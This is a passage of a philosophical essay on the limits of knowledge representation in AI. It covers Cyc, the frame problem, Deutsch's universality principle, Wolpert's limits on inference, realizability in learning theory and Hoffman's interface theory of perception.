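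According to Yuxi Liu's history of the project, excerpted in *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025), Cyc eventually grew to about 30 million assertions and took $200 million and 2,000 person-years to build. That is roughly seven dollars and seven minutes of work per assertion.

Cyc could answer many questions whose answers nobody had entered, such as how many thumbs Abraham Lincoln's maternal grandmother's mother had. Answering quickly was harder. A language that can express "Israel believes the U.S. wanted Arafat to receive the Nobel Peace Prize" is too rich for any general method of inference to be fast, so the team wrote more than 1,100 specialised reasoners, one of which only balances chemical equations. Cyc could also fall back on a general theorem prover, but Lenat reports that the prover ran out of time on more than a million queries in a row, and that the team turned it off about ten years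 before he and Marcus wrote. The only effect he noticed was that Cyc sometimes ran slightly faster.

Lenat compared writing the knowledge by hand to priming a pump. He expected that once Cyc knew enough, it would learn the rest by reading, starting in the mid-1990s. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc's makers considered it ready for use. But in 2023, the year Lenat died, people were still checking every new assertion by hand. Liu concludes that the project failed. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), which is sympathetic to Cyc's aims, calls its reception by outsiders lukewarm and suggests that the project's secrecy may be partly to blame. Wolfram, in *Logic, Math and AI*, considers Cyc a magnificent experiment that showed the need for frameworks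 beyond logic.

Liu's verdict seems right about Lenat's goal. But the hard parts of the project were thinking of all the assertions and getting the machine to find the few that mattered at a given moment. Nearly every assertion was easy to state once someone had thought of it, so the project didn't fail because of facts that nobody could state. Lenat and Marcus concede one possible exception, that English may not be able to express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener. This recalls Hofweber's point that a photograph may capture what a sentence can't.

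### Moving a cup

Suppose a robot has to take a red cup from a cupboard and put it on a table. Its programmer gives it two rules:

- After Move(x, p), the position of x is p.
- After Paint(x, c), the colour of x is c.

The robot can infer from these that the cup will be on the table. It can't infer that the cup will still be red, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving a thing changes its colour. The programmer has to add that if x had colour c before Move(x, p), it has colour c afterwards. Logicians call such a statement a frame axiom. The frame problem, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, is how to do without most of these axioms.

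The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains that a programmer needs almost M × N frame axioms for M kinds of action and N properties, since most actions leave most properties unchanged. A kitchen with 100 actions and 500 properties would need nearly 50,000 statements like "wiping the counter does not change the colour of the teapot". If a tenth of Cyc's concepts in 1995 had been actions and another tenth properties, it would have needed close to 100 million such statements, a hundred times the number of assertions it had.

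The obvious remedy is a single default rule that a property stays as it was unless there is evidence that something changed it. Classical logic can't express this rule, because in it a new premise never removes an old conclusion. If we learn that the robot moved the cup into a pot of paint, we have to withdraw the conclusion that the cup is still red. Researchers spent years developing logics that allow this. In a well-known example, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a victim. Some early logics allowed the conclusion that the gun had unloaded itself during the wait and the victim had survived, because this involved no more exceptions to the default rule than the story in which the gun stays loaded and the victim dies. Later versions deal with such cases, and according to the encyclopedia the logical problem is more or less solved.

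The qualification problem, which McCarthy identified in 1977, concerns the conditions an action needs in order to work. The robot will move the cup to the table unless someone has glued the cup to the shelf, the handle snaps, the table is gone, and so on. McCarthy's example is that turning the key starts a car unless there is a potato in the tailpipe.

Suppose the robot's vocabulary contains 100 conditions that could matter. If each one either prevents the move or doesn't, regardless of the others, 100 "unless" clauses are enough. But conditions can interact. For example, glue stops a weak arm but not a strong one. There are 4,950 pairs of conditions, 161,700 triples, and 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations altogether. Here too, the robot can assume by default that the move will work unless it knows of something that prevents it, but it can only know about glue if its vocabulary includes glue.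 The number of "nothing else changed" clauses is large but finite once someone has fixed the actions and properties. The "unless" clauses for the real world can't be counted this way, because nobody knows a vocabulary that covers everything that could go wrong.

Philosophers took the frame problem to be about relevance. When a robot takes a cup from a shelf, a spoon in the cup moves too, and the robot must update its belief about the spoon. But it can't re-examine every belief it has each time it acts, so it has to consider only the relevant ones, and these depend on the task. A robot making tea needs to know that it can now fill the cup, while one cleaning the cupboard needs to know that the shelf is now bare. Jerry Fodor argued that no rule can determine in advance which beliefs are relevant, because any of them could turn out to be.

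Fodor also pointed out that whether "most things don't change" is true depends on which properties we count. He defined a fridgeon as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Turning off the fridge then changes every particle in the universe. Nobody would put fridgeons in a robot's ontology, but no rule of logic excludes them.

### Three explanations of the difficulty

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought the project misunderstood skill. He argued that beginners follow rules, but an experienced driver sees what the situation requires without consulting facts about roads. He also argued that adding rules about relevance would lead to an endless regress. The system would have to recognise its context by the features relevant there. To know which features were relevant, it would need a wider context, which it would have to recognise in the same way. Cyc's microtheories are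 open to this objection, since something has to choose the right one. Someone defending Cyc could answer that the regress stops at a default context, and that people also misjudge situations.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, rejected the use of a stored description. He built mobile robots whose sensors drove their motors through layers of simple behaviours, and he wrote in 1990 that "the world is its own best model". A robot that looks for the cup whenever it needs it stores no belief about the cup's position, so it has nothing to update and needs no frame axioms. This works well as long as the sensors can distinguish situations that call for different actions. McCarthy's heating system also relied on its sensors, and it couldn't tell a stuck valve from a working one. Dreyfus agreed with Brooks in part, but he thought such robots avoided the frame problem without solving it, because they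 respond to a few fixed features of their surroundings and not to changes in what those features mean.

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, who criticised Cyc's assumptions in print in 1991, thought the difficulty began before anyone wrote an assertion. On his view the world doesn't come already divided into objects. An agent has to pick out, or "register", a part of the world as a cup, and whether a cup with a spoon in it counts as one thing or two depends on what the agent is doing. Cyc's staff had already done this work, so Cyc inherited their categories without the ability to form them. Lenat could reply that children inherit most of their categories too, but children can also change the ones that work badly, and in Cyc a member of staff usually did this.

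### Screwdrivers and small worlds

The biologist Johannes Jaeger, the computer scientist Andrea Roli, the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman and the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke have turned these doubts into a claim about all algorithms, including neural networks. (Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reach a similar conclusion from the limits of mathematical models.)

One of the group's main examples is a screwdriver. It can drive screws, open a tin of paint, wedge a door, scrape putty off a window or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. Its uses depend on what else is at hand and what somebody wants, so they have no definite number, and they have no natural order in which one leads to the next. The group concludes that no algorithm can list them all, and that an algorithm therefore can't discover a new use as a person can.

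Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, explains the general point using the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, every problem is well defined and all the information is explicit. In a large world, information is scarce, ambiguous and often misleading, and the first task is to find out what the problem is. Jaeger thinks organisms live in a large world because they have to keep themselves alive, which also gives them goals of their own. An algorithm has only its instructions, its computational environment and its data, which together make up a fixed "digital ontology". Jaeger writes that "the algorithm's model of the world is its world". The algorithm has only one way of framing a problem, so it can't switch to another.

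The argument that the uses of a screwdriver can't be listed is weaker than it looks, because things with no natural order can still be listed. A simple program can print all possible texts in order of length, and every use that can be put into words will appear among them. The hard part is telling the real uses from the rest. Turing proved that no machine can produce a complete list of the computable numbers, even though such a list exists, but he started from an exact definition of what a machine does. "Use of a screwdriver" has no exact definition, so no such proof is available here.

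People can't list all the uses of a screwdriver either. Someone who has to open a tin of paint without an opener notices that the screwdriver's flat tip would fit under the rim of the lid, and tries it. If organisms differ from algorithms here, the difference must be that organisms can recognise a new use when they need one and algorithms can't. People can test whether machines can do this.

### What learned systems acquired without the rules

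Lenat was sure that a machine couldn't learn common sense from scratch, because "learning occurs at the fringe of what one already knows". One of his test cases was the pair "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence" and "because they advocated violence". "They" refers to the police in the first sentence and to the demonstrators in the second, and he thought that statistics about words could never settle this. Language models now resolve such pronouns routinely, after training that mostly consists of predicting the next token. In 2023, though, Lenat and Marcus reported that ChatGPT, after stating that Romeo kills himself, said there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. Current models rarely make such mistakes.

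Lenat was wrong about how a machine could get everyday knowledge, and Dreyfus was right that this knowledge didn't have to take the form of rules. Nobody wrote frame axioms or rules of relevance for language models. They learned from stories in which people put cups on tables and the cups stayed the same colour. Training also determined how much each token in a text affects the way a model processes the others. This doesn't answer Fodor's question about how relevance is possible in principle, and models do miss things that matter. But their performance makes it hard to argue that no computation can handle relevance well enough to be useful.

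A language model's knowledge is also written down, in a sense. At 100 characters each, Cyc's 30 million assertions would take up about 3 gigabytes, and a language model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes. Both are finite descriptions in a fixed format, though people can't read the model's weights as they can Cyc's assertions.

Jaeger could therefore say that his claim still stands. He argues that the correlations a language model finds were already in its data, however well hidden, and that the model has no access to anything beyond them. A language model doesn't use Cyc's rules, but its input must still consist of tokens from a fixed list, and each of its internal states is a list of numbers of fixed length.

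But a system with a fixed input format doesn't need a fixed ontology. English uses only 26 letters to write about far more than 26 subjects. No single number in McCarthy's camera image stands for a chair, yet a program that takes the whole image as input can represent chairs, and could come to represent kinds of object its designers had never thought of. A fixed format does set a limit when it gives two different situations the same input. If a robot's camera can't show that a screwdriver's handle is cracked, the robot can't learn to see the crack, although it might find it by pressing on the handle. Human eyes also have a fixed number of receptors, so this limit applies to organisms as well as algorithms.

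There is also some direct evidence on whether an algorithm can change how it frames a problem. *Realize What Matters* (Theologitis, Light and colleagues, 2026) describes R3CON, a system based on Vervaeke's theory of how people find what is relevant. One of its tasks was to identify the people the count killed on his voyage to England and during his stay there, using the letters, diaries and newspaper cuttings in Bram Stoker's *Dracula*. One cutting reports an unidentified corpse lashed to a ship's helm. The corpse can be identified as the captain's only from the ship's log, where he writes that he plans to tie his hands to the wheel.

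R3CON uses a language model to summarise what each document contributes to the task, then to summarise each document again with all the other summaries in view, so that a detail can become relevant on the second reading. The model then designs a data structure for the question. For *Dracula* it grouped the deaths into those at sea and those on land, and for some financial questions it chose a hierarchy instead. R3CON found all 13 victims, which nine other systems failed to do. On two sets of questions about large collections of documents, it beat the best of those systems by about 20 and 8 percentage points.

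This counts against the claim that an algorithm has only one frame, but it isn't a complete test, because people chose the task and Stoker had already put the voyage into words. A harder test would put a machine in a workshop with an unfamiliar fault and see whether it found a use for a tool that nobody had described. Jonathan Richens and colleagues have proved that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, so success across many such faults would be evidence that the machine had more than stored examples.

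Another reply concerns the group's reasons for thinking that life itself is beyond algorithms. They rely on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that an organism produces all the parts that do the producing, and that no computer program can simulate this circle. In *The Origin and Evolution of Information Handling*, López-Díaz, Sayama and Gershenson (2024) accept that a single automaton can't capture it, but show that one version of Rosen's scheme is equivalent to a group of automata that exchange messages. They still describe life as "hypercomputational", meaning beyond what any Turing machine can compute. These two views are hard to reconcile, because if the automata and their messages are ordinary ones, a single Turing machine can simulate them all by running each automaton in turn.

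Jaeger's point about goals doesn't depend on any of this. A language model doesn't have to stay alive, and the people who train it decide what counts as doing well. That may be a good reason to deny that it is an agent in his sense, but it doesn't show that the model is unable to represent something about screwdrivers. A hired carpenter doesn't know less about wood because someone else decided what to build.

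## A computer inside the world it has to model

Jaeger and his colleagues think that the format of an algorithm limits what it can represent. The best argument against this view comes from physics. If it is sound, a computer could in principle reproduce the behaviour of any physical thing, including a carpenter looking for a use for a screwdriver.

### Universal computers and universal minds

Turing described one machine that can do the work of all the others. It reads the table of any machine from its tape and then does whatever that machine would do. An ordinary computer is universal in this sense, apart from its limited memory. Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, turned this into a claim about nature. He proposed that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system, which has to include any object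 that people can experiment on. By "perfectly" he meant that no experiment on the inputs and outputs could distinguish the computer from the system. People now call this the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. (Alonzo Church arrived at his own definition of computability in 1936, the same year as Turing.)

Turing's machine couldn't satisfy the principle in a classical world, because a classical ball can be at any of a continuum of positions and the machine has only countably many possible inputs. But classical physics is false. Deutsch described a quantum computer and argued that, as far as anyone knew, it could simulate every real finite system. Quantum computers can't solve any problems that Turing machines can't, though. According to *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), a Turing machine can simulate a quantum computer, but may need exponentially more time.

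The principle is a conjecture about physics, and Deutsch presents it as one. He compares it to the conservation of energy, which no single observation could refute, but which a well-tested theory could refute by contradicting it. Logic doesn't rule out a device that determines whether any given program will ever finish. In his view, people can do arithmetic only because the laws of physics happen to allow machines and brains that add. In *The Deutsch Files II* (Naval, 2024), he says that computers are universal according to the best physics we know, "which could be wrong".

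The basic rules of quantum theory don't settle the matter either. They require a system's evolution to be unitary, which means roughly that it loses no information. Physicists can write down a unitary evolution that flips a switch if and only if a given program eventually finishes. Nobody has found such a process in nature, but *Computable functions, quantum measurements, and quantum dynamics* argues that physics, computer science or both will need new concepts to resolve the conflict between quantum theory and the limits of computation.

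Deutsch applies the principle to minds. In an article for the Oxford Martin School, he argues that a machine with general intelligence must be possible, because a program could reproduce whatever a brain does. By the same argument, a brain is a universal computer, so it differs from any other thinker only in speed and memory, and people can add to both. The astronomer Martin Rees thinks that aliens might grasp things that we can't, just as we grasp quantum mechanics and apes don't, and that extra hardware wouldn't help us. Deutsch answered in *David Deutsch*, his interview with Patel, that any special hardware in the aliens' heads could only be another computer. An artificial part that computed the same signals and passed them to the rest of our brains would do the same job. If he is right, nothing is beyond us in the way that quantum mechanics is beyond apes.

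One reply in the forum discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* is that only a machine with infinite memory is truly universal, and people don't have infinite memory. This is true but doesn't matter here, since Hofweber's definition of an ineffable fact already allows unlimited memory. A better reply in the same discussion is that, with a large enough notebook and enough time, the commenter could calculate a certain absurdly large number by following rules but still wouldn't understand the result, because he couldn't relate it to anything else he thinks.

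I think this is the weak point of the inference.

A laptop running the thermostat's program is a universal computer, but it still has only three beliefs, because its ontology depends on the program. Deutsch's principle implies that some other program would do better, but not that the current program will ever turn into it. Deutsch thinks that human minds can always make such a change, and that people who can't follow quantum computing mostly lack the culture that would let them learn it. That may be true, but it is a further conjecture about minds that the physics doesn't establish.

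Deutsch also distinguishes prediction from explanation. A huge arrangement of dominoes could test whether a number is prime, with one particular domino staying up if it is. Someone could follow every collision and work out that this domino will never fall without learning anything about prime numbers. By the same standard, a computer could simulate a system perfectly without understanding it.

### A lamp that does the opposite

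Deutsch's computer is also a physical object, so it is part of the world it has to simulate. Suppose a computer must announce at noon whether a lamp will be on or off a minute later, and an engineer has connected the two so that "on" turns the lamp off and "off" turns it on. Every announcement will be false, however fast the computer is and however much information it has. Announcing a probability doesn't help, because the engineer could make the lamp come on whenever the announced chance of "on" is one half or less, and stay off otherwise. Every announced probability would then be wrong by at least one half.

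Someone in the next room who hears the announcement can always predict whether the lamp will be on, and so can another computer that isn't connected to the circuit. Even the first computer can store a correct description of the wiring and infer, once it has said "on", that the lamp will be off. Gäb's example of the number that no philosophy paper can correctly print is similar. Neither fact is ineffable, although a particular speaker can't state it in a particular way.

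The physicist David Wolpert generalised the argument in 2008, assuming almost nothing about how a computer works. He defined an inference device as anything that someone can set to a yes-or-no question and that then gives an answer. Such a device can infer a quantity if, for each value the quantity might have, some setting makes the device answer correctly whether the quantity has that value. No device can infer everything, because none can infer the opposite of its own answer.

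Wolpert also proved that two devices can't each infer the other's answers, provided that the setting of one doesn't restrict the setting of the other. Suppose the first is set to the question "Will the second answer yes?" and the second to "Will the first answer no?" The first is right only if the two answers are the same, and the second is right only if they differ, so at least one of them is wrong. The proof doesn't depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or a shortage of computing power. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) reports that Wolpert found similar limits on observation, on control and on inferences about the past, and that later work extended them to the conclusion that nothing inside the universe can model all of it.

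In a related 1995 result about measurement, Thomas Breuer showed that an observer can't distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. Suppose a world has ten switches, four of which make up the observer. The world has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states and the observer has 2⁴ = 16, so each state of the observer goes with 64 states of the world. The observer can keep records only in its own four switches, so two states of the world that differ only in the other six leave it with the same record. A larger observer can distinguish more states, but even one made of nine switches can't distinguish the two positions of the tenth.

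An agent may still have a complete theory of its world. If the other six switches always copied the observer's, the observer could deduce the state of everything from its own state. Self-description isn't a problem in itself either, since programmers have written programs that print their own complete text. Breuer's result excludes an observer that could read off the exact state of its world whatever that state is. Similarly, the inhabitant of the Game of Life can know the rules of the grid but can't record every cell.

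### A world bigger than the agent

In 2024, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton proposed the big world hypothesis, which is that in many problems the world is far larger than the agent, so the agent lacks the capacity to learn the best policy. They argued that such an agent does better if it keeps adjusting an approximate policy to its current circumstances. For example, a delivery robot with only enough memory for one detailed street map should store the map of the street it is on and replace it when it turns onto another. This idea is narrower than Savage's large world because it concerns the agent's size, not whether anyone has defined the problem.

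A bigger computer wouldn't solve this, because it would still be part of the world. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) built their mathematical version of the hypothesis on that fact in *The World Is Bigger!*. One of their examples is the Game of Life, a grid in which each cell's next state depends only on itself and its eight neighbours. A large enough grid can carry out any computation, so a region of it can work as an agent, with some cells receiving input, some storing its internal state and some showing its output. They prove that such an agent has a finite capacity, can't produce some patterns of behaviour, and observes the rest of the grid only partially.

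They then define a quantity called interactivity, which measures how well an agent can go on adapting. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x, and let K(x | y) be the length of the shortest program that prints x when y is available as input. An agent's interactivity is

K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour).

If the agent always does the same thing, both terms are small and so is the difference. If it tosses a coin 1,000 times, both terms are about 1,000 bits, so the difference is again close to zero. But if it has already recorded 1,000 coin tosses and now repeats them, the first term is about 1,000 bits and the second only a few, so its interactivity is nearly 1,000 bits. Storing the tosses takes memory, and Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity.

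No program can calculate K in general, so they use prediction errors as a substitute. The agent tries to predict its own future inputs and outputs. Its score is the error that a frozen copy of its predictor would make, minus the error that the predictor makes as it continues to learn. They prove that an agent that maximises this score is limited by its capacity, and that it does worse than it could if it stops learning. The claim about learning follows almost directly from the definition of the score, since an agent that stops learning scores zero. The claim does not hold for some ordinary goals. For example, a thermostat keeps a room at the right temperature without learning anything.

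Their experiment used an agent that observed only its own actions. It compared two kinds of network for choosing those actions: a linear one, whose layers only multiplied and added, and a nonlinear one, whose layers also replaced negative numbers with zero, a common step in modern networks. The linear network sustained its score. Its actions formed a wave that kept changing shape, so a predictor had to keep learning to follow it. Adding layers raised the score a great deal, and widening them raised it slightly. The nonlinear network's score collapsed, and its actions had no predictable structure. This is evidence that some standard networks are bad at continual learning, but it isn't evidence about the size of the world, because the experiment had no world outside the agent.

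The big world hypothesis is probably true of any agent that people will build, but it doesn't imply that any facts are ineffable. Each cell of a grid is easy to describe, and an agent that can't store them all is like a person who can't list all the distances between grains of sand. The practical danger is that an agent with too few internal states will treat two situations as the same when they call for different actions.

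### When the true world is not on the list

Many theories of learning avoid this danger by assuming realizability, the condition that the true world is among the hypotheses the agent can consider. A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a weight, predicts with the weighted average, and after each observation raises the weights of the hypotheses that predicted it best. If the true hypothesis starts with weight w, the learner always gives the actual observations at least w times the probability that the true hypothesis gives them. Its total extra surprise therefore never exceeds log₂(1/w) bits. For a starting weight of 1/1,024, the limit is 10 bits, even if the learner goes on forever. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) points out that the learner's predictions converge on the truth even in a world whose future doesn't resemble its past.

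Without realizability, a learner can become almost certain of a false hypothesis. Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 25% of the time or 75% of the time. After some tosses, the odds in favour of 75% are 3 to the power (heads − tails). In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100. If there are 100 more heads, the odds are 3¹⁰⁰ to 1, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷ to 1, in favour of 75%. If the tosses continue, tails will eventually take the lead, and the learner will become just as certain of the other hypothesis.

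The computer scientist Marcus Hutter designed an ideal agent, AIXI, that considers every computable environment. It gives more weight to environments that shorter programs can generate, and it chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. If its environment is computable, the true hypothesis is among those it considers, a condition called realizability. AIXI meets this condition only because it is separate from its environment. AIXI itself isn't computable, because it would have to run infinitely many programs, some of which never produce their next output, so no computable world can contain it. Its hypotheses also describe only the environment it interacts with through its inputs and outputs, so none of them describes AIXI as a physical thing that someone could unplug.

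Meulemans and colleagues instead describe agents that form hypotheses about whole universes, including themselves, and so predict their own actions along with everything else. This raises the same problem as the lamp, because a universe may contain something that does the opposite of whatever the agent predicts. To handle such cases, they use a device from earlier work called a reflective oracle, which answers questions about the probability that a program will give a certain output, even if the program consults the oracle itself. When a program asks about its own output and does the reverse, the oracle answers at random, which makes the probability exactly one half. Either answer is then acceptable, since the true value lies on the boundary between them. With this device, the agents' hypotheses include the true universe. But no computer can implement a reflective oracle exactly, so real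 agents could only approximate this ideal.

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel take a different approach in infra-Bayesianism, a theory they began to publish in 2020. It allows hypotheses that describe the world only partially. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges each action by its expected result under the worst distribution in the set. For the coin, one hypothesis could be that the chance of heads is between 25% and 75%, which is true. An agent that believes this will refuse to bet a dollar on heads at even odds, because in the worst case it expects to lose 50 cents. It will accept if a win pays four dollars, because its worst-case expected gain is 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 dollars.

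Infra-Bayesianism requires only that an agent's hypotheses include a true partial description of the world. This is much more realistic than requiring the complete truth when the agent is smaller than its world. If the hypotheses include such a description, an agent that can learn from its mistakes will eventually do about as well as the description guarantees. But some true descriptions are useless. "Anything might happen" is always true and guarantees nothing. The agent also still needs the vocabulary for a useful partial description, so infra-Bayesianism reduces the harm from missing concepts without supplying them.

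### Landgrebe and Smith's gamble

A critic could say that we can't get even useful partial descriptions of the systems that matter most. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that people and their surroundings are complex systems, which constantly change the conditions under which they operate. A computer can only run a model, and they think nobody will ever have an adequate model of such a system, so they conclude that artificial general intelligence is impossible.

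Their central concept is ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters, in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average over all players grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a typical player wins about half the rounds, and one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, players who started with $100 have more than $13,000 on average, but the typical player has about 52 cents. Only about 14% of players have made any money, and a few enormous winners account for the average.

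Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning. A network that does well on its training data is sure to do well later only if the later data come from the same source. In a non-ergodic world they don't, so past success doesn't guarantee future success. Large networks can approximate any continuous function, but that doesn't answer the objection, because training may not find the right function and there may be no fixed function to find.

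Landgrebe and Smith also reply to Deutsch. Simulating a brain would require the equations for roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, the initial state of each, and the surroundings the brain interacts with, and nobody can measure all that. An exact simulation of one brain would also reproduce only one history, and would not predict what happens in an open environment. Their objection that nobody can find a suitable program is fair against anyone who treats the principle as a method for finding one, but Deutsch claims only that such a program exists.

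The gamble doesn't support much of this, however, because a few lines of code model it completely even though it is non-ergodic. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that it is a simple case and doesn't carry over to real complex systems, but then the difficulty of modeling those systems must come from something other than non-ergodicity. The Bayesian guarantee requires realizability, not ergodicity, so their argument depends on the claim that a machine's hypotheses will never include the true world or anything close enough to it.

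A second difficulty is that they believe human beings manage without such a model. They are materialists who say the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation. If so, a physical system can act well in an open environment that nobody can model. They can answer that a machine could do the same only by copying the brain, which nobody can model either, but they need an argument that copying the brain is the only way.

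Learned systems can sometimes cope with conditions outside their training range. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to control simulated bodies whose mass and damping were either half or one and a half times the usual values, then tested them on bodies with different values. At the usual values, which lie between the two used in training, an agent without memory did as well on two of three bodies as a comparison agent trained with full information. At double the usual values, outside the training range, it did worse than the comparison agent on all three. An agent that could also use its last 32 observations and actions did at least about as well as every other method in all the tests, presumably because it could work out from recent movements how the body now behaved. However, Jeen changed only two properties, and had chosen them in advance.

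Public roads are a harder test, because nobody chooses in advance what will happen on them. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has published studies covering tens of millions of miles without a human driver, in which its cars were in far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Pedestrians, weather and other drivers combine in ways that no training set contains, so this is strong evidence that a machine can act well in an open environment without a complete model of it. It also counts heavily against Landgrebe and Smith's reason for their conclusion about general intelligence, because their argument about changing data would apply to driving too. The conclusion itself could still be true, since driving is only one task.

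A system that performs well on average can still fail in unusual conditions. Suppose a driverless car enters a stretch of freeway that is closed for construction. It would be treating a closed road like an open one, though the two call for different actions. A car's software can represent that a road is closed, so the incident would be evidence that this car's system lacked the distinction or failed to apply it, not that no system could make it.

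The gamble is a useful warning because an average over a whole fleet can hide what happens in rare conditions, though Landgrebe and Smith give a different reason. Human drivers make different mistakes, so a confusing freeway closure will catch only some of them, whereas cars that run the same software may all make the same mistake on the same night. A low crash rate over many millions of miles is weak evidence about that risk if almost none of those miles involved a closed freeway.

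## Simulated creatures that perceive payoffs instead of quantities

A thermostat's three internal states are enough for its job, and they don't have to resemble anything in the room. Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, thinks human perception works much the same way. He argues that natural selection, which favors animals that survive and reproduce, has given them senses that guide useful action but hide the world as it is.

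Most vision scientists think human perception is mostly veridical, meaning that its structure matches that of the thing perceived. They usually argue that animals that saw more accurately left more offspring. Stephen Palmer, for instance, wrote in a standard textbook that vision is useful "precisely because it is so accurate".

Hoffman calls his alternative the interface theory of perception, after the desktop of a computer. A file's icon may be blue and sit in the corner of the screen, but the file itself is neither blue nor in a corner. Two files in one folder may be stored on different parts of the disk, and the desktop is useful because it hides such details. Martínez's *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* discusses one of Hoffman's biological examples, an Australian jewel beetle. The male will choose a certain kind of beer bottle over a female, presumably because the shiny brown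 glass looks like her wing cases.

Hoffman extends this to people and everything they perceive. With Singh and Prakash, in *Exploring the interface theory of perception*, he argues that space, time, shape and position belong to the human interface, so nobody can describe reality correctly in those terms. They predict that physicists will find that space and time aren't fundamental, and even that neurons cause none of our behaviour. They think scientists can still propose and test theories in other terms, so they don't conclude that facts about reality are ineffable.

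### A best guess against an average

*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, by Prakash, Stephens, Hoffman and colleagues, offers a theorem in support of this theory. The theorem concerns a creature that must choose among options, such as territories or foods. Each option is in some state w, which is worth f(w) in fitness, but the creature has only a percept x of it. The creature also knows how common each state is and how often each state causes each percept, so Bayes' rule gives P(w | x), the probability of each state given the percept.

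The "truth" strategy finds the single most probable state for each percept, looks up the fitness of that state, and chooses the percept with the highest result. The "fitness-only" strategy never settles on one state. For each percept, it calculates the average fitness over all the states, weighted by their probabilities,

F(x) = Σ P(w | x) f(w),

and chooses the percept with the highest average.

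Their example has three foods and two percepts, which could be smells:

| Food | Share of all food | Fitness | Chance of smell A | Chance of smell B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/7 | 20 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 3/7 | 4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 3/7 | 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

When a creature smells A, the probabilities of foods 1, 2 and 3 are 1/13, 9/13 and 3/13. When it smells B, they are 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5. A creature using the truth strategy takes A to be food 2, worth 4, and B to be food 3, worth 3, so it always eats A, ignoring the one in five chance that B is food 1, worth 20. But the average fitness of A is (20 + 9 × 4 + 3 × 3)/13 = 5, and the average fitness of B is (20 + 4 + 3 × 3)/5 = 6.6, so a creature using the fitness-only strategy eats B.

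In a single free choice, the fitness-only strategy can't do worse on average than the truth strategy, because by definition it picks the option with the highest average payoff. Prakash and colleagues extend this to competing populations. They prove that if fitness functions and the frequencies of states could be almost anything, the fitness-only strategy will drive the truth strategy to extinction with a probability of at least (n − 3)/(n − 1), where n is the number of percepts. This lower bound is 0.5 for 5 percepts, 0.8 for 11 and 0.98 for 101.

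The exact formula is doubtful. It depends on how often the two strategies favour the same percept, which Prakash and colleagues estimate by dividing n by the number of pairs of different percepts, n(n − 1)/2. With two percepts, this gives 2, which can't be a probability. If the strategies chose independently and at random, they would agree with probability 1/n, and the bound would hold. But they use the same fitness function and probabilities, so they will probably agree more often. How much more depends on the fitness functions that animals really face.

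Even if the theorem is right, it doesn't show that useful senses hide the world. The fitness-only strategy uses the probability of every state, while the truth strategy keeps only a best guess, so the fitness-only strategy uses more information about the world. Ordinary decision theory would recommend it. A walker who acted only on the most probable state would eat a mushroom that was 90% likely to be edible and 10% likely to be deadly. Someone who refuses the mushroom isn't perceiving it less accurately. Prakash and colleagues say they put both strategies in this form only so that the two could compete, and that they don't think perception makes inferences about an objective world at all. The theorem doesn't test that view, because it assumes an objective world with its own probabilities.

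### Two colours for four amounts

The theorem also assumes that both creatures have the same percepts, but Hoffman's broader claim is about which percepts will evolve. A small game shows why he expects them to track payoffs.

Suppose a resource comes in amounts 0, 1, 2 and 3, all equally likely, with payoffs of 0, 10, 10 and 0. Water is a bit like this, since an animal can die of thirst or drown. A creature sees two independent samples and takes one of them, but it can perceive each one only as red or green.

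One possible creature sees 0 and 1 as red and 2 and 3 as green. Its percepts keep the order of the amounts, because every green amount is larger than every red one. But red and green samples each pay 10 half the time, so the creature earns 5 on average whatever it chooses. Another creature sees 0 and 3, which pay nothing, as red, and 1 and 2, which pay 10, as green. It earns 10 unless both samples are red, which happens a quarter of the time, so it averages 7.5. Seeing the exact amounts wouldn't raise this average, because when both samples are red, neither pays anything.

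The more successful creature perceives only payoffs, so it can't distinguish a drought from a flood, since both have low payoffs. Hoffman and others ran larger games of this kind over many generations, and creatures whose perceptions preserved the order of the amounts almost always died out. The exception was when payoffs always rose or always fell as the amount increased, because perceptions that track payoffs then preserve the order too.

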